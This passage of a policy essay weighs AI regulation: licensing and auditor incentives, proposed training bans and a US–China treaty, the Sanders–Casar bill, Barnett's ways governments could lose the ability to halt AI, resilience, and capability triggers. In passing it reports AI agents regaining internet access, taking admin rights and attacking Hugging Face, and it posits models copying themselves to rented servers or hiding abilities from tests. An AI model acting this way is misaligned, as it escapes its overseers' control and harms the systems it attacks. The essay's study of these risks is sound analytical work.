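Preemption would be less objectionable if the federal law were stronger than the state laws it replaced. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged an earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan to be the best federal framework yet proposed, but harmful on balance because it overrode so much state law. After they narrowed the preemption, he called the FRONTIER Act the best AI safety bill introduced in any jurisdiction. Trahan's rewrite would go further and let states keep any law more protective than the federal one.

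### Would licences protect the leading companies?

A company may welcome a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its rivals a larger share of their revenue. If meeting a licensing rule cost $20 million a year, that would be about 0.06% of Anthropic's revenue for the year to September 2026, but 20% of the revenue of a start-up that earns $100 million a year.

From 1938 to 1978, an American airline needed permission from the Civil Aeronautics Board to fly between states. The board considered whether the public needed another airline, and existing airlines could argue that it didn't. Between 1950 and 1974, the board received 79 applications to enter the main market and granted none. Congress ended this system in 1978. Fares fell and new airlines appeared, even though they still needed the FAA's safety approval. So the danger to competition comes mostly from letting a regulator decide who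 may compete, much less from making everyone pass the same safety check.

Thresholds protect small developers from the cost. The Illinois law's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and only a handful of companies are big enough to need a verifier under the FRONTIER Act. But a start-up with a dangerous model avoids the strictest checks, even though liability is also least effective against companies with few assets. Basing the duties on what a model can do would be safer, and the government could pay for small companies' tests.

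### Inspectors who can afford to report bad news

The FAA lets aircraft manufacturers' own employees do much of the checking on its behalf, because it lacks the staff to do it all. Boeing's employees did much of the checking for the 737 MAX. The plane had new software that could push its nose down based on data from a single sensor, and FAA officials didn't fully understand how powerful Boeing had made it. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. An AI regulator will face the same pressure to delegate, since the developers employ most of the experts.

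The Los Angeles Times suspects regulatory capture in OpenAI's June proposal to make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small federal body, the main US overseer of AI. It notes that almost every AI company belongs to a consortium run by the centre's parent agency. Membership alone is weak evidence, because standards bodies usually include the industry. The newspaper's comparison with Sam Bankman-Fried is more worrying. He wanted the weaker and poorer of two financial regulators to oversee cryptocurrency. Congress should therefore find out how many inspectors a regulator has and whether it can issue orders before accepting an industry's choice.

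Who pays the inspector also matters. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues report a two-year trial with 473 factories, run with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, each factory chose and paid its auditor. Auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, while independent measurements put the figure at 59%. For the other group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their measurements rechecked. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

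The FRONTIER Act adopts part of this approach. A developer couldn't make an auditor's pay depend on the result, and neither party could have a financial interest in the other. Verifiers would send their reports to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't ask for a more favourable draft first. Verifiers could also lose their licences if models they had verified proved unsafe. But the developer would still choose its auditor and verifier, and a firm that wanted to keep a client worth millions of dollars a year would have much the same motive to report favourably as the auditors in Gujarat. Congress could remove that motive by funding verification through a levy on developers and letting the regulator assign the verifiers.

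An inspector also needs to see models that nobody outside the company can use. California already requires large developers to send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use. Illinois has passed a similar requirement that isn't yet in force, and the FRONTIER Act would require summaries about every three months. An attack can start and finish between summaries. In July, OpenAI's agents regained internet access on the 8th and had finished attacking Hugging Face by the 13th. The bill would also give a verifier access at any time, so the verifier could read the logs directly, but it would have no power to make the company wait before starting the next test.

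## Bans and limits on training, and how they could become unenforceable

No law now in force requires developers to get permission before training a model. Verifiers can only test a model that already exists, so many people who think a sufficiently capable AI system would be uncontrollable want the law to limit or ban training itself.

### Why a ban would have to cover training

Barnett (2026) gives practical reasons for this in *The Closing Window*. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He points out that a developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model but only a few to run it. Inspectors can find a hundred thousand chips because they fill a large building and use as much electricity as a sizeable town, but a few chips are harder to find because they fit under a desk.

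Weights are also easy to copy. Those of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, and training itself produces many copies, because developers spread the model over many chips and save its weights at intervals. Even if a developer obeyed a government's order to delete a dangerous model, the government couldn't prove to a rival country that no copy had survived. An inspector can watch workers cut up a missile and then count the remaining missiles, but watching them wipe a disk doesn't show whether another disk holds a copy. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

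Once a dangerous model existed, governments would have to monitor any computer that could run it, which Barnett thinks may be too difficult. He counts a model as dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe itself, if it could substantially help build one that would, or if somebody could modify it to do either. This definition is so broad that a cautious government might struggle to show that any frontier model falls outside it.

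### A treaty to limit training

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), including Barnett, set out a detailed plan for a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone, and that the next closest developer would probably take a couple of years if both countries paused.

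The treaty would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. Developers would need approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and inspectors would monitor them. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the treaty would forbid training runs as large as some that companies had already completed when it was proposed, though people could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous.

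To enforce the limit, governments would have to know where the chips are. Police and intelligence agencies would look for existing chips using sales records, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored data centre. (The H100 is an AI chip that Nvidia launched in 2022, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.) Inspectors would check whether the chips in monitored data centres were running existing models or training new ones. They would need physical access at first, though mechanisms built into the chips might later do some of the checking.

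Better algorithms let developers get the same capability from less computation, so the treaty would restrict research as well as computation. It would cover research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or monitoring less reliable, with exceptions for narrower systems such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the restricted research. Governments would interview them and encourage whistleblowers, and inspectors would check that permitted training runs used only approved methods.

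Countries that refused to join or broke the rules would face export controls and sanctions, and the coalition would disrupt their projects if necessary. Barnett says explicitly that extreme cases might call for military force.

The restrictions could last for decades. They might end once researchers had spent years solving alignment problems and agreed on methods that would work for superintelligence. Some people hope for a much shorter pause, because AI systems could do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues reply that this would mean relying on early systems that might be misaligned or too weak to solve the problem.

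Another weakness of this relatively mild plan is that it leaves the chips in place, so a country that abandoned the treaty could start a large training run quite soon. Scher and colleagues consider decommissioning the chips and the factories instead, which might give other countries a decade or more to respond. They prefer to keep existing AI services running and rely on strong verification and enforcement.

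They acknowledge other drawbacks too. The world would lose some benefits of more advanced AI, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections might reveal secrets. Neither government wanted such a treaty when they wrote the paper. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, and adding restrictions if political support grows.

### The Statement on Superintelligence and the bills in Congress

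The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, is much shorter than the treaty by Scher and colleagues and has attracted far more support. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it "safely and controllably" and the public firmly supports doing so. Tens of thousands of people signed the statement. Signing a statement is easy, however, and this one didn't specify who would judge the consensus or how anyone would enforce the ban. Scher and colleagues wrote their treaty partly to supply those details.

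In the US Congress, Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of other advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and safety rules. The pause would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold the department's secretary would adjust each year, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that wasn't already available. If the bill makes no exception for repairs, the pause would stop a company from retraining a model to correct a dangerous fault.

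After the pause, developers would have to submit plans to the department before starting work and get its approval before releasing a system (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). The department would have complete access to developers' data centres, according to Wilkins's *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (2026). People who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison.

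Superintelligence has been difficult to define. Sanders and Casar's summary from early September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, which some existing models arguably do already. By the time the sponsors introduced the bill, they were describing a system that exceeds human abilities in most areas, or one that could destroy or disempower humanity, according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The later definition is better, but an official would still have to know whether to compare the system with an average person or with the best expert.

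The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call reports that these would include the ability to deceive people, modify their own functions or help someone design a biological weapon. Leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour, so the ban could cover systems that millions of people use if it is read strictly, but might cover nothing until it was too late if it is read loosely. According to the summary by Sanders and Casar, the new agency would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. If Barnett is right about copies, the agency could never be sure that it had destroyed them all.

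The treaty's thresholds are at least ten times lower than those in European and Californian law, whereas the bills in Congress use the same levels as those laws:

| Training operations | What would apply, or already applies, above this level |
|---|---|
| 10²² | Approval and monitoring under the treaty of Scher and colleagues |
| 10²⁴ | Prohibition under the same treaty |
| 10²⁵ | Sanders and Casar's pause; the EU's presumption of systemic risk |
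| 10²⁶ | California's reporting duties; compulsory federal testing under a 2025 Senate bill |

The 2025 Senate bill, Josh Hawley's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would have the Department of Energy test the largest models. It would fine developers at least $1 million a day for refusing, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. In March 2026, Sanders proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed an AI safety law. That would limit the supply of computing power, but companies could still train whatever they liked in their existing data centres.

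Sanders and Casar's bill would direct the government to seek international agreements, but the American pause would take effect without them. Critics told Casar that it should start only once agreements are in place. If Scher and colleagues' six-month estimate is about right, a pause by the United States alone wouldn't delay superintelligence for long. It could still give American regulators time to write rules, and might make an offer to China more credible.

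The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group that wants a deal with China, praised the sponsors but preferred "a more measured approach". The November elections improved the bill's chances, although Wilkins notes that moderate Democrats may not support it. The sponsors will have to reintroduce it when the new Congress begins in January, and President Trump could veto it. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that he told the United Nations in September his government would encourage superintelligence, his preferred term for AI in general.

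### How governments could lose the ability to limit training

Supporters of the bill expect to have more votes later, but votes would not be enough if governments could no longer restrain AI development by then. Barnett asks whether the American and Chinese governments could still do so if they became convinced in a few years that it was unacceptably dangerous. He describes 15 ways they could lose that ability, divides them into four groups and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

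| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Governments can't track existing chips; they can't track new production | Operators get round the monitoring |
| Training thresholds | Algorithms keep improving; new methods need far less training | Developers split training among small clusters; limits on research fail | |
| Dangerous models | Somebody trains one; somebody releases one; somebody releases one that can operate without people | | |
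| Politics | | Society depends on AI and supports it; the balance of power changes | Companies block restrictions; states refuse inspections; nobody enforces the rules |

Limits on training are hard to enforce on chips that governments can't find. Smuggled chips often have no paperwork, and a government that expected a ban might hide a stockpile. Even an honest government may not want foreign inspectors in a military data centre, which would leave its rivals unsure what is inside. If a rival's inspectors didn't trust the monitoring equipment, the last resort would be to switch the chips off and let the inspectors confirm it, but this would also shut down the AI services that ran on them.

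Training thresholds work only if dangerous models need large clusters. Developers could evade the thresholds by splitting one training run among many small clusters connected over the internet. Frontier companies and smaller groups already publish research on how to do this efficiently. Governments might respond by limiting how much memory an unmonitored cluster can have, or by asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Some models also become more capable when they do more computation before answering, which a rule based only on training operations would not account for.

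All three pathways involving dangerous models are almost impossible to reverse, mainly because models can be copied. The worst case is a released model that can obtain computing power and copy itself to new servers without help. Barnett cites a report by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, that considers responses as extreme as shutting down the global internet or using electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics, though even these might fail.

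The political pathways are mostly easier to reverse, at least in principle, than the spread of an algorithm to thousands of engineers, because a government can change its mind about inspections. Dependence on AI is harder to undo, since Anthropic's suppliers are counting on hundreds of billions of dollars that depend on continued growth, and patients, soldiers and office workers may come to rely on AI. A war between the United States and China would make negotiation nearly impossible and give both sides a reason to build more powerful systems.

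Barnett's ratings are his own judgements, and he works for an institute that wants development to stop. The ratings seem reasonable for anything that spreads by copying. But a pathway can be irreversible without making limits on training unenforceable. Algorithms have improved every year so far, yet governments could still restrict frontier training today because it takes so many chips.

This makes it hard to say when it will be too late. Barnett accepts that there are no clear points of no return and that governments may recognise one only after passing it, so he concludes that they should act early. His uncertainty is a good argument for precautions with few downsides, but a weaker one for a ban that could last decades, since the point of no return might also be a long way off.

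Most of what he recommends for now is fairly cheap. Governments would track large stocks of chips, require new chips to report their location, and limit exports of the machines that make them. They would also fund research on monitoring, require developers to report dangerous capabilities, and exchange information with rivals. American policy in 2026 partly conflicted with this advice, because the Commerce Department approved large sales of advanced chips to Chinese buyers before moving to tighten its export controls.

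### When sixteen chips would be enough

The effect of better algorithms is the easiest to calculate. Consider someone who owns 16 H100s, the most that the treaty would allow outside a monitored data centre. Each performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision that developers commonly use for training, and a well-run cluster might achieve about 40% of that. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so the cluster can perform

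$$16 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 3.15\times10^{7} \approx 2\times10^{23}$$

operations a year. Suppose that the first catastrophically dangerous model would take 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train with today's methods, about as many as the largest training run that outsiders had estimated by the end of 2025. It would have to become 2,500 times cheaper before the small cluster could train it in a year. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, the time this takes is

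$$t = \frac{\ln 2500}{\ln g}$$

Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate of 3 for g, and Barnett cites estimates from 3 to 60. The table also includes a made-up value of 1.3, for a world in which limits on research mostly worked, and a column for the case in which someone secretly combines ten such clusters without losing efficiency.

| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Years until one 16-chip cluster is enough | Years until ten combined clusters are enough |
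|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 30 | 21 |
| 3-fold | 7 | 5 |
| 60-fold | 2 | 1.3 |

The calculation assumes that the rate stays constant and that gains measured on other models also apply to dangerous capabilities in a small one. Either assumption could be wrong. A single discovery can bring as much progress as years of ordinary research. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of about 7, according to a study that Scher and colleagues cite.

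It also ignores memory. Sixteen H100s hold 1,280 gigabytes, and the usual training methods need around 16 bytes per parameter, so a model of more than about 80 billion parameters wouldn't fit. Amazon's Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters. Whoever used the small cluster would need a model that is smaller and also takes less computing power to train. They would also have to know the right method in advance, because there would be little computing power left for failed experiments. These obstacles suggest that training would take longer than the table shows. But the owner could let the run continue for more than a year, or use less precise arithmetic, which is faster.

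The chip limit is a good defence of the treaty's outright ban, because a 16-chip cluster would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. But the same cluster would pass 10²², the level at which a developer needs approval, in only 18 days. An owner who did this without approval would be breaking the rules, but there would be no inspector present to detect it.

Governments could respond to better algorithms by lowering the chip limit. Reducing it from 16 chips to one would gain about two and a half years if efficiency tripled annually, or eight months if it rose 60-fold a year. After that, they would have to start monitoring ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and say it is certainly not morally desirable, so they want to restrict research as well. If they are right about the danger, a ban that covered only chips would stop working at some unknown point.

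### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against nonproliferation

Nonproliferation policies limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI. Examples include licences for large training runs, export controls on chips and bans on publishing weights. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue against nonproliferation and recommend resilience, which means preparing society to limit and absorb harm whatever its source.

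They doubt that nonproliferation can work for long, because the knowledge needed to build powerful models is already widespread. Researchers around the world have read the main papers, and the cost of reaching a given capability keeps falling. They also expect criminals and hostile governments to train models without applying for a licence.

They also expect enforcement to become more draconian. Today a government could watch a few dozen large data centres. As training got cheaper, it would have to watch smaller companies, then universities, and eventually people at home. Each restriction would seem to follow from the last, so a country that accepted the first might find it hard to refuse the others.

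Their third objection is that nonproliferation creates single points of failure. If only a few companies can build powerful models, hospitals, banks and government offices will depend on the same ones, and a single flaw could affect them all. In the early 2000s, worms spread rapidly among computers that ran Microsoft Windows because so many of them shared the same weaknesses. A society that relies on restricting AI to a few companies may also neglect its other defences, leaving it badly exposed if somebody leaks a model's weights.

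Narayanan and Kapoor add that drastic measures would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology, because the country would have concentrated power in a few companies and agencies to prevent a disaster that would not have happened anyway.

### Kaplan's reply to Miotti

Another dispute is over the benefits of AI that a ban would forfeit. In Persuasion, Andrea Miotti called for an international treaty to ban superintelligence. Jerry Kaplan replied in the same magazine that such proposals are unrealistic and ineffectual. He says Miotti's argument becomes much more plausible if "destroy humanity" is replaced with "save humanity". For instance, somebody could use AI to design a deadly virus, but others could use the same AI to develop a vaccine quickly, perhaps even one that works against all such viruses, and a ban might prevent both.

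Kaplan wants independent experts to monitor, test and approve at least the more powerful AI systems, and he thinks an international statement should condemn the use of AI to make viruses. This is closer to how drugs are regulated than to Huang's wish for speed.

His substitution works fairly well for misuse, where the result depends on who uses the AI and how, but less well for loss of control. If nobody could steer a superintelligence, nobody could tell it to make the vaccine, or at least be sure it would do only that. So the argument is convincing only to people who already agree with Kaplan that control won't be a serious problem.

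Even for misuse, defence may come too late. A laboratory may need months to develop, test and manufacture a vaccine while a virus spreads. Scher and colleagues similarly argue that engineers might eventually secure computer networks against AI-assisted attacks, but perhaps only after the attacks had begun. Their treaty would still permit some medical AI, because it would allow narrow systems for particular applications and leave existing general models available. But it would delay any cure that needed a more capable general model, and people could die during the delay.

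### How well the objections hold up

Many people know how to train AI models, but a few factories produce nearly all advanced AI chips. Those factories depend on a few suppliers of specialised memory and of the machines that print circuits, and new ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature. A country that understood every published paper still couldn't train a frontier model without enough chips. The spread of knowledge is therefore a weak objection today, at least to limits on the largest training runs. It gets stronger as better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed.

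Supporters of a ban cite nuclear inspections as evidence that rivals can accept intrusive checks. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the first START treaty in 1991 despite deep distrust. Under that treaty and an earlier one, American inspectors spent years at the gates of a Russian missile factory, checking what came out. Barnett thinks leaders might accept something similar for AI if they believed the alternative was a race that would end in catastrophe.

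The comparison with START inspections works well for large data centres, which are easy to find and have few owners, but poorly for small clusters. Sixteen H100s fit in two servers and use about 20 kilowatts, too little to stand out on a company's electricity bill. Missile inspectors also didn't have to worry about interrupting the work of banks and hospitals or seeing a private company's trade secrets. START limited weapons that both governments already had and understood, whereas a ban on superintelligence would limit something neither has seen.

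The strongest objection to a ban is that enforcing it would be draconian, and supporters partly agree. They want to restrict research so that governments won't have to monitor home computers later. But restricting research is intrusive too. Officials would regularly interview scientists about their work, and some research in mathematics and computer science would become illegal. Unless progress in algorithms slowed for some other reason, a government that wanted a lasting ban would have to interfere with thousands of researchers soon or millions of computer owners later.

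Scher and colleagues answer the charge that their treaty is authoritarian by comparing it with what they expect to happen without it. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, they argue, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world, which would be far worse than a register of chips. But the reply works only if superintelligence is coming and somebody might succeed in controlling it. If it isn't coming, the world would live under the surveillance and gain nothing. They also suggest safeguards, such as narrow powers and international oversight, but these would help only if governments respected them.

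The worry about single points of failure is partly right, because the treaty would concentrate the hardware. Barnett would like governments to limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encourage those buyers to rent time in large data centres instead. This would make chips easier to track, but it would also give the big cloud companies more power over everyone else and make their data centres more attractive targets. The treaty needn't leave every hospital with the same supplier, though, because it wouldn't reduce the number of existing models, and anyone could still run an open one on a small cluster.

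Resilience also has a limit, because some attacks may be much cheaper to carry out than to defend against. Scher and colleagues give biological weapons as a possible example. That is a reason not to rely on resilience alone, but better hospitals, screening of orders for synthetic DNA and more secure software would be useful with or without a ban. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a government could become complacent after passing a ban, but it could avoid this by paying for resilience as well as the ban.

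Their objections are much weaker against the modest measures on Barnett's list than against the treaty. Requiring the owners of very large clusters to register them wouldn't stop anyone from training a model, and it would hardly affect a university or a start-up. Yet a government could later use the register to enforce a ban, which is why Barnett recommends registration and why people who worry about draconian enforcement may oppose it.

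## Choosing rules without knowing which view is right

Governments have to decide on measures such as a register of AI chips before anyone knows which view is right. A register would be a sensible precaution if nobody could control a superintelligence, but if AI is normal technology, it would be at best a nuisance and at worst a tool of surveillance.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe this choice as a dilemma in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, because protecting against one danger can make the other worse. Central control over the most capable systems might contain a superintelligence, since a government can watch a handful of developers. But they worry more about what people will do with AI, from terrorism to business practices that increase inequality, and central control gives more power to the few who are best placed to abuse it. Open access spreads that power and helps people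 defend themselves, but nobody could recall a system that turned out to be uncontrollable.

They doubt that a compromise between the two views would work. Licensing thirty companies instead of three, for example, might leave too many developers to watch and still shut out everyone else. They prefer policies that people with very different values can accept and that do little harm if the assumptions behind them are wrong.

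The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, thinks the dilemma is less sharp than this. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* points out that a treaty to slow down the leading American and Chinese companies would limit those companies' power as well as the risk of losing control. That is true of measures that bind the leaders, but licences and export controls can leave the leaders in place and keep others out.

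### Resilience and its four categories

Narayanan and Kapoor propose resilience as an alternative to central control. They take the idea from Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens, who compare it with three other ways of governing a new technology. Risk analysis and precaution require officials to judge the dangers in advance, which is difficult with AI. Liability applies after the harm, when the cause may be hard to prove. Under a resilience policy, the government prepares in advance without having to know which harm is coming. It also prepares for shocks that haven't hurt anyone yet, such as the theft of a model's weights.

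Narayanan and Kapoor sort the measures into four categories:

1. **Protecting society in general.** Governments would support a free press and fair labour markets, which help a country cope with many kinds of shock.
2. **Building the capacity to respond.** They would fund research on AI risks, hire technical experts, cooperate internationally and require developers of high-stakes systems to be transparent.
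3. **Direct defences.** These include early warning systems, compulsory reports of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers, and incentives for defenders, such as software developers, to use AI.
4. **Spreading AI and its oversight.** Governments would encourage competition and open model releases, make AI widely available for defence, and divide oversight among several regulators.

They call everything except the last category "no regret" policy, meaning that it would help no matter what AI turns out to be. That description is fair for protecting whistleblowers and reporting incidents, but less certain for using AI for defense. An AI system that repairs widely used software has access to that software, and people would regret giving it that access if nobody could control the system.

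Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that open releases might make a superintelligence harder to control. They would still cautiously encourage such releases for now, and they want governments to be better prepared to change course.

### Why Narayanan and Kapoor reject probability estimates

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, from their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue against resolving the dilemma by estimating how likely each future is and choosing the policy with the lowest expected harm. A car insurer can estimate risks from past accidents, and an astronomer can calculate the risk of an impact from a model of how asteroids move. Human extinction from AI has no comparable past cases and no reliable model, so the estimates are personal guesses.

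Guesses about the risk of extinction from AI differ widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too small to see on the chart of the results.

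Track records don't show whom to believe, because forecasters can greatly exaggerate rare risks without damaging their scores. Narayanan and Kapoor consider two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that this forecaster was less accurate under a common scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score. They also suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high, partly because people who already expect AI to transform the world are more likely to join the field.

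Their main objection to using these figures is that a liberal democracy shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that wants to ban open models should therefore give the people who use them a better explanation than a guess. The figures also convey little. For example, when Lina Khan led the Federal Trade Commission, she gave a 15% chance of catastrophe as evidence of her optimism.

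The AI Futures Project replies that great uncertainty is no reason to act as if AI is safe. In early March 2020, some people correctly predicted a pandemic by extrapolating from the spread of COVID-19 in Wuhan, while others thought that this required too many unproven assumptions. The example shows that waiting for a well-founded probability can be a mistake, though it doesn't mean that every alarm is justified.

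The AI Futures Project also points out that Narayanan and Kapoor worry about AI eroding social trust, even though nobody has a precise model of that either. As a reader commented under the newsletter essay, its claim that restricting AI would probably increase the risk of extinction is equally uncertain. Narayanan and Kapoor have good reason to refuse to base a law on a figure of 3%, but that doesn't show the law would be a mistake.

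### Keeping the option to halt

Governments needn't decide now whether to restrain AI. Barnett argues that the ability to do so later is valuable even to a government that sees no case for restraint today. Much of the monitoring needed to stop AI development would also be needed to slow it or to make developers use particular safety methods. His suggestions include stationing inspectors permanently at AI companies, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at American reactors. He concedes that much of this would be less useful to a government that relied on liability and company reports.

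Barnett, Narayanan and Kapoor all want governments to be able to change course, but they disagree about what would prevent it. Narayanan and Kapoor fear dependence on a few companies and their models. Barnett is more worried that chips and models will spread until nobody can take them back. The AI Futures Project agrees with Barnett, arguing that a government that suddenly wanted to tighten sanctions on terrorists would find it easier with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies. The comparison is convincing about stopping something quickly, but a country with only a few banks is also in more trouble when one of them fails.

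Officials could also misuse an option to halt. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that a badly designed power could let a government slow down every company except its favourite. Publishing the conditions for a halt in advance would make this harder.

### What a capability trigger needs

A capability trigger is a rule that requires a particular response once AI systems can do a particular thing. Companies' safety frameworks already rely on such rules, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls "if-then commitments".

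Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, point out that such rules settle who acts and how, without anyone having to predict when action will be needed. This makes agreement easier, because someone who thinks a dangerous capability will never arrive can accept a strict rule about it, expecting it never to apply.

A trigger needs a measurable sign, someone with the authority to act on it, and a prepared response. Existing commitments are weak on all three.

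*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) found that companies hadn't defined their thresholds well and generally didn't specify the tests that would detect a breach. Training computation is easier to measure, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent training runs above a critical size. But computation is only an indirect measure of danger, and it becomes less reliable as algorithms improve. Tests of dangerous abilities are more direct, though a model that detects a test may not show its full abilities.

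Companies mostly decide for themselves whether to pause development. Someone who wouldn't lose revenue from a pause should be able to order one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 developers on whether they had a policy of pausing development until their safeguards were good enough. None scored above 50%, and eight scored 25% or less. The paper credited Anthropic with a promise to pause training, which Anthropic dropped in February 2026.

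To show what preparation involves, Mengesha and colleagues imagine that an unreleased model copies itself to rented cloud computers. Somebody has to notice, and an agency has to take charge and have the legal power to make the cloud company shut the machines down. The team lists 65 capabilities that a government might need in an AI crisis, and has rated 13 of them in a pilot. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 were rated indispensable, meaning that the response would fail without any one of them. At most two people rated each capability, and the team doesn't put much weight on the exact results.

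The preparations also have to work in an emergency that nobody fully foresaw. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's official list of risks from 2008 to 2020, but the plans didn't allow for a virus that people without symptoms could spread.

The attack on Hugging Face shows how a trigger might work. Suppose a law had required developers to end all similar tests within an hour if an agent obtained administrator rights nobody had given it, and to get an inspector's permission before resuming them. OpenAI's security team saw this happen a week before the attack, but the company resumed testing three days later. Under the law, the inspector deciding whether to allow the restart would have had good reason to ask how the agents had been communicating.

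A trigger may still come too late, for the reasons Barnett gives for acting early. Developers would therefore have to test during training and stop well short of the suspected danger, which would cause more false alarms. A government could limit the disruption from these by starting with a small response, such as pausing one company's automated research, and reserving a national halt for stronger evidence.

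### A worked comparison of three policies

Suppose a government has three options: product rules alone, such as liability and audits; those rules plus a prepared option to halt; or an immediate ban on developing more capable AI. The costs in the table are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. "Regret" is how much more a policy costs than the best policy for the future that occurs.

| Policy | Cost if AI is normal | Cost if it is uncontrollable | Greatest regret |
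|---|---|---|---|
| Product rules only | 2 | 1,000 | 980 |
| Product rules plus a prepared option to halt | 4 | 100 | 80 |
| Immediate ban | 20 | 20 | 18 |

If p is the probability that advanced AI is uncontrollable, the expected costs are

$$\text{rules only: } 2+998p \qquad \text{with option: } 4+96p \qquad \text{ban: } 20$$

Product rules alone have the lowest expected loss if p is below about 0.2%, the prepared option does if p is between about 0.2% and 17%, and the ban does if p is higher. The middle range includes the tournament's median estimates of 0.38% and 3%, as well as 12%. Extinction by 2100 isn't the same as uncontrollability, but the comparison suggests that even very rough probabilities can be useful, because people whose estimates differ by a factor of thirty can still choose the same policy.

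A government that agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor about probabilities could do without such estimates and choose the policy that minimises its greatest possible regret. That policy would be the ban, because a regret of 18 is much smaller than 80 or 980. Giving up probabilities therefore doesn't always protect people from drastic restrictions.

But the result depends on the loss assigned to the ban. If AI is normal technology, a ban might forgo decades of medical and economic progress, so perhaps its loss in that column should be 200. The ban's greatest regret is then 198, and the same method picks the prepared option. The method switches to that option when the ban's loss in the normal case reaches 82. With a loss of 200 for the ban, the prepared option also has the lowest average loss for any p between 0.2% and 71%.

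The figure of 100 for the prepared option hides another assumption. If a successful halt costs 20, like the ban, and a failed one costs 1,000, then 100 implies that the halt works about 92% of the time. If it works only half the time, the figure rises to 510, and the option is cheapest only when p is between about 0.4% and 3.2%. Two officials who both think p is 5% would then choose differently, if one trusted the halt and the other didn't. (The table also assumes that the ban itself works.)

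The size of the catastrophe also matters. If the loss were 100,000 and the halt worked 92% of the time, the ban would have the lowest expected loss for any p above 0.2%. Some people think extinction is incomparably worse than any other disaster because it would prevent all future lives, and on that view even a very small probability could justify a ban. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward makes it rational to believe in God.

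Two people could agree about how likely AI is to be uncontrollable and still disagree about a ban, because the decision also depends on other inputs. Some are factual, such as how often a halt would work, and rehearsals could improve that estimate. Others, such as how much extra weight to give to extinction, are questions of value that no experiment will settle.

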